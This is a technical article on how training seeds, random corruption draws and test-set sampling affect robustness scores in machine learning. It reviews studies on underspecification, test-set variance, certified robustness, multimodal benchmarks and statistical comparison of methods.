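A run's score on one test is also a weak predictor of its score on another. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy under each corruption, and between accuracies under different corruptions. All the 95% confidence intervals included zero. With 50 runs, each interval extends almost 0.3 to either side of the estimate, so the data rule out strong correlations but not moderate ones.

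### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which of these models it returns, and the models may behave differently on data from other distributions.

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If the data show a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits perfectly, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. A program that fits the early data will return one pair or the other depending on its starting guess, and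 more data from the same early weeks won't show which is right.

Something similar can happen in an image classifier. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and one corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. The weight for that pixel never affects an answer during training, so it keeps its random starting value. On clean test images, where the corner is also black, every run gives the same answers. When noise brightens the corner, the random weight affects the total, which changes by a different amount in each run.

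Two ResNet-50 runs with nearly the same clean accuracy give different answers on 16% of the clean images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Such disagreement lowers a deep ensemble's confidence.

Models can also fail on new data for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-trained run would learn to use it, and all runs would fail on unmarked skin. A large spread between runs suggests underspecification instead. If some runs of a recipe handle pixelation better than others without losing clean accuracy, the training data do not force the failure.

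### Real differences and sampling error

Some of the spread between runs has nothing to do with the quality of the networks. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 seeds and got accuracies between 89.01% and 90.83%. The standard deviation was only 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would span about 1.8 points, so the range alone is not enough to support Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Picard also suspected that many published improvements are overstated because researchers had, knowingly or not, picked a lucky seed.

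*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tested whether runs that score well on one set of images also score well on another. It split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scored 60,000 runs on both. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, because their seeds had happened to suit the images in the first half.

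To see how this can happen, let ε_i be the share of runs that get test image *i* wrong. If a run's mistake on one image makes its mistakes on other images neither more nor less likely, the score of a run is like the result of *n* independent coin flips, each with its own bias. The variance of the scores across runs is then

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i).

Suppose every run gets the same 8,800 of 10,000 images right and the same 200 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 1,000 right. Average accuracy is 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points across runs. No run is better than any other, and their order would change on a new set of 10,000 images. Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the spread. The usual formula for sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n) with *p* the average accuracy, doesn't account for this, so it gives a larger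 value of 0.26 points.

For CIFAR-10 networks that had trained for 64 passes through the data, the formula for independent errors predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess is evidence of real differences. Jordan proved that

n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i)]

is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, the one that would remain on an unlimited supply of test images from the same source. Its square root came to 0.033 points. The method does detect real differences where they exist. After only four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the estimated true one 0.52, so networks that stop training early really do differ in quality.

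For tasks with two classes, the error rate alone can predict the harmless part of the spread. Jordan proved that the variance across runs on *n* test images is, on average, the error rate divided by 2*n*, plus almost exactly the true variance. The proof requires that among images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% are cats, and that the same holds at every other percentage. The error-rate term alone closely matched the measured spread in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. But the requirement is a form of calibration, so it may well fail on corrupted images.

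Jordan then trained 1,000 smaller networks, ResNet-18s, on ImageNet. They averaged 71.0% accuracy on the validation set, with an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points. The next table gives the estimated true standard deviations on that set and four others.

| Test data | True standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in the same way | 0.071 points |
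| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

All seeds are practically equal on ordinary photographs but not on drawings, where the true spread is more than seven times as large. Jordan expects 50 runs to typically include two that differ by more than a point on drawings.

The 1,000 runs also give firmer evidence on whether runs that do well on one test set also do well on others. The squared correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 0.14, probably because both contain many sketches. For every other pair of test sets, it was below 0.01. Low correlations with clean accuracy are partly unavoidable, because only about 8% of the variance in validation accuracy reflects real differences between networks. Even if a network's true accuracy on clean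 photographs completely determined its accuracy on drawings, the squared correlation between the measured scores would be only about 0.08.

### Checking the pixelation result

None of these test sets contains artificial corruptions, so the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found for pixelation need their own check. Their paper gives averages for the runs, not the results for each image that Jordan's formula requires. But for a given average accuracy, the formula has its largest value when all images are equally hard, and it then equals p(1 − p)/n. With 50,000 images and 19.7% accuracy, the standard deviation from sampling error is therefore at most

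√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 points.

Variances subtract, so the part that sampling can't explain is at least √(2.4² − 0.18²), which is still 2.4 points after rounding. The same calculation for the other tests on ResNet-50 gives:

| Test | Observed standard deviation | Most that sampling error could explain | Least that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0 |
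| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 0.18 | 2.4 |

Almost all of the spread under pixelation, contrast and motion blur comes from real differences between runs. A run that does well on pixelated images would also do well on new pixelated images, unlike the lucky seeds on CIFAR-10. On clean images, sampling error could account for all of the spread. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the spread of their networks' scores with the spread expected if errors fell on the networks at random. The spread was consistent with chance on clean images but far larger than chance would produce on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50).

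It is less clear why runs diverge on shifted data. Jordan notes that the results fit a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied a simple classifier and found that its behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data depends heavily on its starting weights. The corner pixel example works this way, but nobody has shown that this mechanism is the main cause in large networks.

Chance differences other than the starting weights also affect results. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training began. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks gave different answers on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Fixing the seed therefore makes a result repeatable but no more typical. Changing one setting while keeping the seed in effect produces a new random run, so the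 change in the score reflects both the setting and chance.

### Which corruptions behave this way

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) responded to these findings in *Accuracy on the Line* because their own results seemed to conflict with them. They had compared hundreds of different models and found that clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy under many shifts, including fog and changed brightness. They accept that some corruptions in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, do not follow this pattern, but stress that others do. They call the evidence for underspecification in image recognition "nuanced" and see no clear contradiction between the two papers.

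The figures from D'Amour and colleagues support this, with runs varying eight times as much under pixelation as under brightness. They also published results for only four of the 15 main corruption types, all at the highest severity, so it would be wrong to put a band of 2.4 points around every accuracy curve for ResNet-50.

The two papers also measure different spreads. Each point in Miller and colleagues' charts is one model, and the models differ in design, size and training as well as seed. Their accuracies vary so widely that a difference of a few tenths of a point between runs would not be visible. On ObjectNet, the average ResNet-50 gets 25.9% right and the average BiT 52.0%, while the standard deviations across runs are 0.2 and 0.5 points. Clean accuracy can therefore be useless for choosing between two runs of the same model even when it predicts well which of two very different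 models will do better.

Miller and colleagues also found a case in which underspecification seems to go well beyond the seed. In a test on images of breast tissue, models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained large when they averaged each model over ten runs. Averaging would have removed most of the seed's effect, so other choices that made little difference to accuracy at the familiar hospitals must have mattered a lot at the new one.

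Their criticism is strongest for a smaller experiment in the 2020 paper that used photographs of skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks and tested whether accuracy on each of four skin types varied more between runs than accuracy on random subsets of the same size. The four p-values were 0.29, 0.54, 0.03 and 0.42. In four independent tests, at least one value of 0.03 or lower occurs by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and on its own it is weak evidence.

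### Calibration between runs

There is less evidence on whether calibration varies between runs. In the main example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the test added a fifth. For two of the networks, they plotted confidence against the actual frequency of disease. The two curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras, so checking calibration on those alone would have given no reason to prefer either network, but they differed clearly for the new camera.

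This shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often, because the researchers chose one pair out of a possible 45. The test set for the new camera was small, with 287 images compared with 3,712 in the standard test. The ten networks' AUC, which measures how well they rank diseased eyes above healthy ones, varied more on the new camera's images than on the standard test (p = 0.007). As the paper describes it, the significance test allows for uncertainty in the two standard deviations, but it does not appear to subtract the extra spread that a smaller test set produces by itself. Jordan's estimator does subtract that spread for error rates.

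The ImageNet runs at least suggest how large the effect on calibration could be. If the networks are overconfident at every level under pixelation, a run with the same confidence as the others but accuracy one standard deviation below average will have an ECE 0.024 higher than usual. If its confidence is also lower, the increase is smaller.

More recently, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) used a framework called ProbeDrift to test probes on data increasingly unlike their training data. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's answer is reliable. The score measures how the quality of the remaining answers changes as one discards those the probe rates least reliable. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0, so the score measures how well the probe ranks answers, not its calibration.

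They trained one type of probe five times, each with a different seed, and tested it on science questions that the model Llama 3.1 8B had answered. The table compares the result from a single seed with the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Layer the probe reads | Training data | One seed | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
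| Middle | Mix of other datasets | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Middle | Different task | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Last | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Last | Mix of other datasets | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Last | Different task | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

The spread grows with the distance between training and test data, as it does for images. In the last row, someone who saw only the single-seed result would conclude that the probe is much worse than random guessing, but on average it is about as accurate. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to almost three times the estimate. The rise from 0.03 to 0.18 is too large to dismiss because of this uncertainty, but the exact figures are rough.

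### Certified robustness

Runs can differ even more in properties that an accuracy test does not measure. One is certified robustness, which Le and Cao (2026) studied in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. A program called a verifier tries to prove that changing each pixel of an image by no more than a set limit cannot alter the network's answer. The score is the share of test images for which it succeeds.

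Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and another ten to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points for the digits and 0.2 points for the frost pictures. The next table shows certified robustness for some of the limits they tried. Each network was tested on only 100 images, so the table also gives the most variation that sampling error could explain. The last column gives the correlation, across the ten networks, between scores on the first 50 images and on the other 50.

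| Data and pixel limit | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Most from sampling error | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Digits, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Frost, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| Frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

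The differences between networks on the digits are clearly real, because they far exceed sampling error and a network that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. For the frost pictures, sampling error could account for much of the spread at the two smaller limits. Le and Cao interpret the weaker correlations there as a sign that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new data. But with 50 images in each half, the correlations would also be low if the networks differed by a few points and the test was too small to detect those differences.

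The contrast with accuracy comes partly from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% for the digits, which keeps the accuracies close together. The limits for the digits also lie where the score falls most steeply, so networks that differ by only 0.001 in the limit they can withstand will differ by about 30 points in the score. Similarly, if accuracy in a severity sweep collapses at a slightly different point in each run, the runs will differ most in the middle of the drop and may agree well on either side.

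The score also depends on the verifier, which had five minutes for each image. An image without a proof may still be safe, so some networks may score lower only because they are harder to verify.

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the standard deviation of 28.9 points for the digits. This comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it does not show that the improvements were due to chance. The ten networks for the digits were trained in the ordinary way, while many of the 11 papers propose training methods designed to make networks easier to certify, and results from those methods may vary less between runs.

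### What averages hide

An average over corruption types can look stable when its parts are not. Suppose someone averages the accuracy of each ResNet-50 run over pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness, with standard deviations of 2.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 points. If the four are uncorrelated, as the weak correlations suggest, the standard deviation of the average is

√(2.4² + 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.66 points.

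Even if the four were perfectly correlated, it would be only 1.05 points. If a run is 5 points worse than usual under pixelation at severity 5, its average over all 15 corruption types at that severity drops by a third of a point, and its average over all 75 conditions drops by less than a tenth. The median across corruption types may not change.

Stacey and colleagues observed the same effect. For the probe that reads the middle layer, the standard deviation after training on a different task was 0.10 on the science questions alone and 0.05 for the average over three datasets. They cite the lower figure to support their main results, which use a single seed. That figure supports the averages but doesn't make the scores for individual datasets any less uncertain.

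Averaging over runs can hide variation too. Five runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points give a mean with a standard error of 1.1 points. The standard error is the relevant figure for judging the training recipe and for deciding how many runs a comparison needs. But someone who deploys a single trained network faces the full standard deviation of 2.4 points.

A small set of runs may also include no bad ones. Each run has a 90% chance of falling outside the worst tenth of possible outcomes, so the chance that five independent runs all do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance is still 35% with ten runs and drops below 5% only with 29 or more. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the worst tenth of ResNet-50 runs classify fewer than 16.6% of images correctly under the strongest pixelation, compared with an average of 19.7%. About one in ten users who train a single network will get a result this poor.

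## Variation when the model stays the same

Large pretrained models cost too much to retrain for a robustness test, and outsiders can often use only the finished model. Studies of these models therefore rarely measure how results vary between training runs. They can still measure how results vary with a single set of trained weights. This variation has three common sources.

Many corruptions are random. Gaussian noise at severity 3, for example, has a different pattern, or draw, each time it is generated. Testing a model on several draws shows whether its score depends on the particular pattern.

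Language models also generate their answers partly at random, choosing each piece of text according to its probability. A temperature setting, which divides the raw scores as in temperature scaling, controls how often they choose less likely pieces. Asking the same question several times shows how much the answer varies.

A tester can also reword a question, or change a detail in it without making the question harder or easier, to see whether a right answer depends on the phrasing.

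Testing one model on a thousand random draws of noise can give a precise estimate of its accuracy under that kind of noise, but it doesn't show how accurate a model from a second training run would be. Similarly, if a model fails on reworded questions, other models trained with the same recipe may not share that weakness.

### New draws of the same corruption

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound together. They used 273 multiple-choice questions, each with all three kinds of input, and applied 14 types of corruption at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For random corruptions, they averaged the results over up to three draws per question.

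The models got between 64% and 84% of the clean examples right. At severity 70, dropped words and image noise each lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average across the models, while distorted sound and low image resolution lowered it by less than 1. The effect of the same corruption also varied widely between models. Image noise lowered accuracy by 3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and by almost 16 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

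Kang and colleagues compared the mean over the three draws with the worst draw to see how much the draw matters. They published this comparison for four models, each in its weakest text, image and sound conditions. The table shows five of the 12 results, with standard deviations across draws in percentage points.

| Model and condition | Mean accuracy | Worst draw | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
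| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sound segments removed, severity 70 | 78.9% | 77.5% | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, words dropped, severity 70 | 64.1% | 62.6% | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, words shuffled, severity 70 | 61.4% | 59.1% | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, image noise, severity 70 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 2.56 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, image partly covered, severity 50 | 70.3% | 67.7% | 2.60 | 1.72 |

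The 12 gaps range from 1.35 to 2.60 points, although the paper's text describes them as about 2 points or less. An unlucky draw could therefore explain a difference of 1 or 2 points between conditions, but not a drop of 11. The gap also tends to grow with the number of draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below.

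Some of these figures are inconsistent. If the lowest of three numbers is 2.56 below their mean, their standard deviation is at least 2.56/√2, or 1.81, but the table lists 1.31. Seven of the 12 conditions have this problem. Missing results could explain part of the discrepancy, because they make the overall mean differ from the plain average of the three draws. The paper also describes its text corruptions as deterministic but lists three random draws for them. The gaps are best read as rough estimates.

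### One interval for examples and draws

A score also depends on which examples are in the test. Kang and colleagues use one bootstrap interval to cover both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the draws. They first average each example's results over its draws, so an example with three draws scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They then resample these scores 1,000 times to get the 95% interval.

To see why this covers both sources, let p_i be the chance that the model gets example *i* right on a random draw. With *n* examples and R draws of each, the variance of the average score is

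(V + W/R) / n,

where V is the variance of p_i across examples and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance between draws of the same example. The averaged scores contain both kinds of variation, so resampling them reproduces both terms.

Suppose a model gets 60% of the examples right on every draw, 20% wrong on every draw, and the remaining 20% right on half of the draws. Its average accuracy is 70%, V is 0.16 and W is 0.05. With 273 examples, the standard deviation across draws is √(0.05/273), or 1.35 percentage points, similar to the published values. The 95% interval extends 5.4 points on either side of the average with one draw, 5.0 with three and 4.7 with an unlimited number. Extra draws narrow the interval only slightly because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of examples.

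The method assumes that the random corruption is drawn independently for each example. If a tester put the same noise pattern on every image, an unlucky pattern could lower all the scores together, and resampling the examples wouldn't reveal that effect.

The published intervals need checking. Those for the four main comparisons all extend exactly 1.00 point either side of the estimate. Intervals for different models and comparisons should not match so closely, and 1 point is very narrow for 273 examples.

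### Filtered examples and shared draws

Before scoring, human reviewers removed images and sounds that they could no longer interpret, which left an easier set of examples. At severity 70, they rejected 83% of the partly covered images. The average drop of about 3 points in that condition is therefore probably too small, and new draws wouldn't correct it if reviewers filtered them in the same way.

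The draw of corrupted text also matters for Kang and colleagues' main result. When the image is very noisy, all 14 models do worse with mildly damaged text (severity 30) than with heavily damaged text (severity 70), by 0.5 to 3.6 points. If they all received the same corrupted files, their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because mild draws that happened to remove more important words would lower every model's score. Testing on new draws of the text would check this better than testing more models.

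For four models, the researchers also asked for a confidence rating of low, medium or high with each answer. On clean inputs, 12% to 23% of the wrong answers had high confidence. With the most harmful combination of damaged text, image and sound, this rose to between 28% and 35%, and ECE rose from 4–8 points to 8–12. With 273 examples and three confidence levels, a perfectly calibrated model could get an ECE of about 3 points by chance, so the lowest clean values may be mostly noise.

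### What a fixed seed leaves out

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested many more kinds of image corruption but used only one draw of each. Its 133 settings consist of 42 corruption types at low, medium and high severity, plus seven changes that are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down. The main comparison covers nine models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

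The study used two sets of questions. On MMBench, removing the image lowers accuracy by 47 points on average, so the models clearly rely on it. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects, removing the image lowers accuracy by only 12 points. The table shows the MMBench results for each model. The last column gives the share of the 42 corruption types that lower accuracy by at most 1 point at low severity.

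| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop, all settings | Largest drop, low severity | Harmless at low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 | 7.0 | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 30.2 | 8.3 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 6.1 | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 | 10.8 | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 31.7 | 9.6 | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 29.4 | 9.5 | 88% |
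| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 33.1 | 7.4 | 79% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 6.3 | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 | 10.7 | 69% |

For every model, the largest drop came from high-severity upsampling, a resizing operation. Most low-severity corruptions were harmless, but low-severity frosted-glass blur caused an average drop of 8.1 points across the nine models, while high-severity darkening lowered the average by only 1.6. As in ImageNet-C, severity levels are therefore not comparable across corruption types.

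Frosted-glass blur became less harmful at higher severity. The average drop for the three Qwen models was 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. For Gemma it was 10.7, 8.2 and 5.5. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a corruption looks to people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for these models.

They fixed the random seed for each image, so anyone who repeats the test gets the same corrupted images. They argue that any case where a higher severity does less harm must reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance". This doesn't follow, because a fixed seed hides the variation between draws without removing it. MMBench had 869 questions in this test, so at 80% accuracy the standard deviation across independent draws could be as high as 1.4 points. That is small compared with the 8.1-point drop under frosted-glass blur, but it could reverse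 the order of two severity levels whose true scores are close.

The researchers' check for such reversals is sensitive to this noise. They count a violation whenever the drop is larger at low severity than at medium, or larger at medium than at high. If a corruption had no effect at any level and the three scores differed only by chance, then, leaving ties aside, the drops would come out in rising order one time in six, and the researchers would count a violation the other five times. JPEG compression comes close to this case, since it lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points at all three levels.

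Results on the smaller question set need even more caution. The paper gives the set's size as 532, but no whole number of right answers out of 532 rounds to the reported accuracy of 31.5%. All nine clean accuracies are consistent with 324 questions, which would make each question worth 0.3 percentage points. On this set, Qwen3-VL-4B appears to do slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones, by about half a point on average, or fewer than two questions. Every drop is measured from the same clean score, so if that score were slightly low by chance, all 133 settings would look less harmful.

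### Random severities

A test can also randomize the severity. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* for programs that predict future measurements, such as air pollution or the power output of a wind turbine, from past sensor readings. They apply eight kinds of fault, including noise, drift, a stuck sensor and missing data, to the past readings and leave the future values unchanged.

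For each fault, the severity is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the missing-data test, for example, the gap grows with severity from nothing to half of the input period. For most faults, a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of the eligible ones. The score is therefore an average over the whole range of severities and over different numbers of sensors, so it can't show the severity at which a forecaster starts to fail.

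Windmann and colleagues report the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault, and how much the error grows relative to clean data. These measures can rank models differently. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster used without further training, had the largest relative deterioration on two of the four datasets, one on electricity transformers and one on road traffic. On the other two, its error on clean data was no better than that of a forecast that repeats the last reading.

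A tester can repeat the evaluation with new seeds for the faults and check whether the ranking of forecasters holds. Repeating it matters most for scores based on the worst fault, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If all eight faults were equally harmful, the largest of eight independent estimates would on average exceed the true value by 1.4 standard errors.

### Right once and right every time

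Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model gets the same examples right each time. Suppose each of three noise draws makes a model fail on a different tenth of the examples. Accuracy is 90% on every draw, and the gap between the mean and the worst draw is zero. But the model gets only 70% of the examples right on all three.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency without corrupting the inputs. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change, for example, the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout. The correct answer may change, but the skill and the difficulty should stay the same. The variants aren't ordered from mild to severe, so the test can't produce a curve of accuracy against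 severity.

The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and used the six answers to estimate the chance that four answers would all be right. If five of the six are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer, so the estimate is one third. They multiplied the estimates for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right, then averaged over families. The table shows the five best models. The last column gives the result if every answer were independent and had the same chance of being right.

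| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | 16 tries across a family, all right | 16 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that had made at least one model fail during development, so these results don't show how often the models fail on everyday questions.

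### Why tries are not independent

If each try independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten tries succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The models in the table do much better than this kind of calculation predicts because some questions are harder than others for a given model.

Suppose one model has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, while another always gets the same 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong. Both score 95% on one try. Over ten tries at each question, the first model is right every time on about 60% of the questions, and the second on 95%. For the second model, one try is enough to tell whether it can answer a question. Most models are somewhere in between. If p_i is the chance of a right answer to question *i*, the chance that *k* tries at a question are all right is the average of p_i^k over the questions, which is always at least the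 *k*th power of the average p_i.

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the second model. Requiring four right answers instead of one lowers its score by only 0.3 points, so it nearly always gets a question either right every time or wrong every time. Repeating a question would reveal almost none of its unreliability, but asking close variants of it does. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try score came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

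Failures on different variants are much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance of getting one variant right four times. If failures were fully independent, it would have a 77.4% chance (0.938⁴) of doing so on all four variants in a family, and the actual figure is 80.5%. But different models often fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants had 11 wrong answers in total.

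Changing the instructions can affect accuracy as much as changing the question. Kang and colleagues compared their standard answer format with two alternatives, one that asked for reasoning first and one that allowed a free-text answer. The format changed accuracy by 0.2 to 7.9 points, depending on the model. Part of the difference may come from answers the scoring program could not read.

Instructions can also change how robust a model appears. When Saxena and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step on MMMU-Pro, its accuracy on clean images rose from 35% to 42%. Its average drop in accuracy over the 133 settings also grew, from about half a point to 3.1 points, although the weights and corruptions were the same.

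## When a difference between two methods is real

Method B may score higher than method A because it is the better method, because its training run was lucky, or because the corruption types or test images happened to favour it. The other explanations a tester has to rule out depend on the claim.

### What a score is made of

Statisticians separate these causes by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall average + method + corruption type + severity + run + interactions + sampling error.

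Each term after the first is the number of points that a factor adds or subtracts. An interaction is the difference between two factors' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the overall average is 60%. In one condition, method B adds 1 point, noise subtracts 15, severity 4 subtracts 8, and this run adds 0.5. B also does better under noise than its average lead suggests, which adds 3, and the choice of test images subtracts 0.2. The score is 41.3%.

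If we subtract method A's score from method B's in the same condition, the overall average and the effects of corruption type, severity and their interaction cancel. The result still contains run effects, sampling error, and the difference between the methods, including how that difference varies with corruption type and severity.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, fit sums of this kind to test results. In one example, they compared the best trained versions of a text summariser and its predecessor on the same articles. The scores were 44.41 and 44.09 on a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap with a reference summary. Because the analysis removed the variation between easy and hard articles, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), even though it was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

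### Three claims

The narrowest claim is that one trained network beats another on a given benchmark, and for this claim only sampling error matters. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a share *d* of *n* images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most √(d/n). With *d* = 20% and 50,000 images, this limit is 0.2 percentage points. For an average over many conditions, a tester can bootstrap by resampling photographs and keeping all corrupted versions of each one together, because results for different versions of the same photograph are not independent. The same bootstrap works for the Brier score. ECE has no value for a single image, so the tester has to recalculate it in every resample, and its upward bias may differ between the methods.

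A claim that one training recipe beats another on the same corruptions is broader than a claim about two fixed networks, so it must also account for variation between training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated intervals computed by resampling only the test items. When runs varied substantially, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between recipes only about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs didn't help, because it also made the intervals narrower. The same intervals are valid for comparing two fixed networks.

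In real models, the gap between variation across seeds and variation from resampling the test set can be even larger. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained the language model BERT from 100 seeds to classify the sentiment of financial news. The standard deviation of its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.006 when they resampled the test sentences and 0.111 across seeds. Published papers had claimed improvements of less than 0.02 between models of this kind. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the settings for each model, so more careful training might reduce the variation across seeds, but a test-set interval from one run would still not include it.

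The broadest claim is that a recipe is better on corruptions nobody has tested yet. This adds the interaction between method and corruption type. If we treat the tested types as a random sample, the standard error of the average difference is

√(σ_D²/K + 2σ_R²/n + e²).

Here K is the number of types, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the true difference across types. The number of runs per method is *n*, σ_R is the standard deviation, across runs, of each run's average score, and *e* is the sampling error. The first term drops out for the claim about recipes on the tested types, and only *e* remains for the claim about two trained networks.

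The table uses 15 types, σ_D = 4 points, σ_R = 0.7 and *e* = 0.2.

| Claim | 1 run per method | 5 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained network is better | 0.2 | – | – |
| This recipe is better on these types | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| This recipe is better on new types | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

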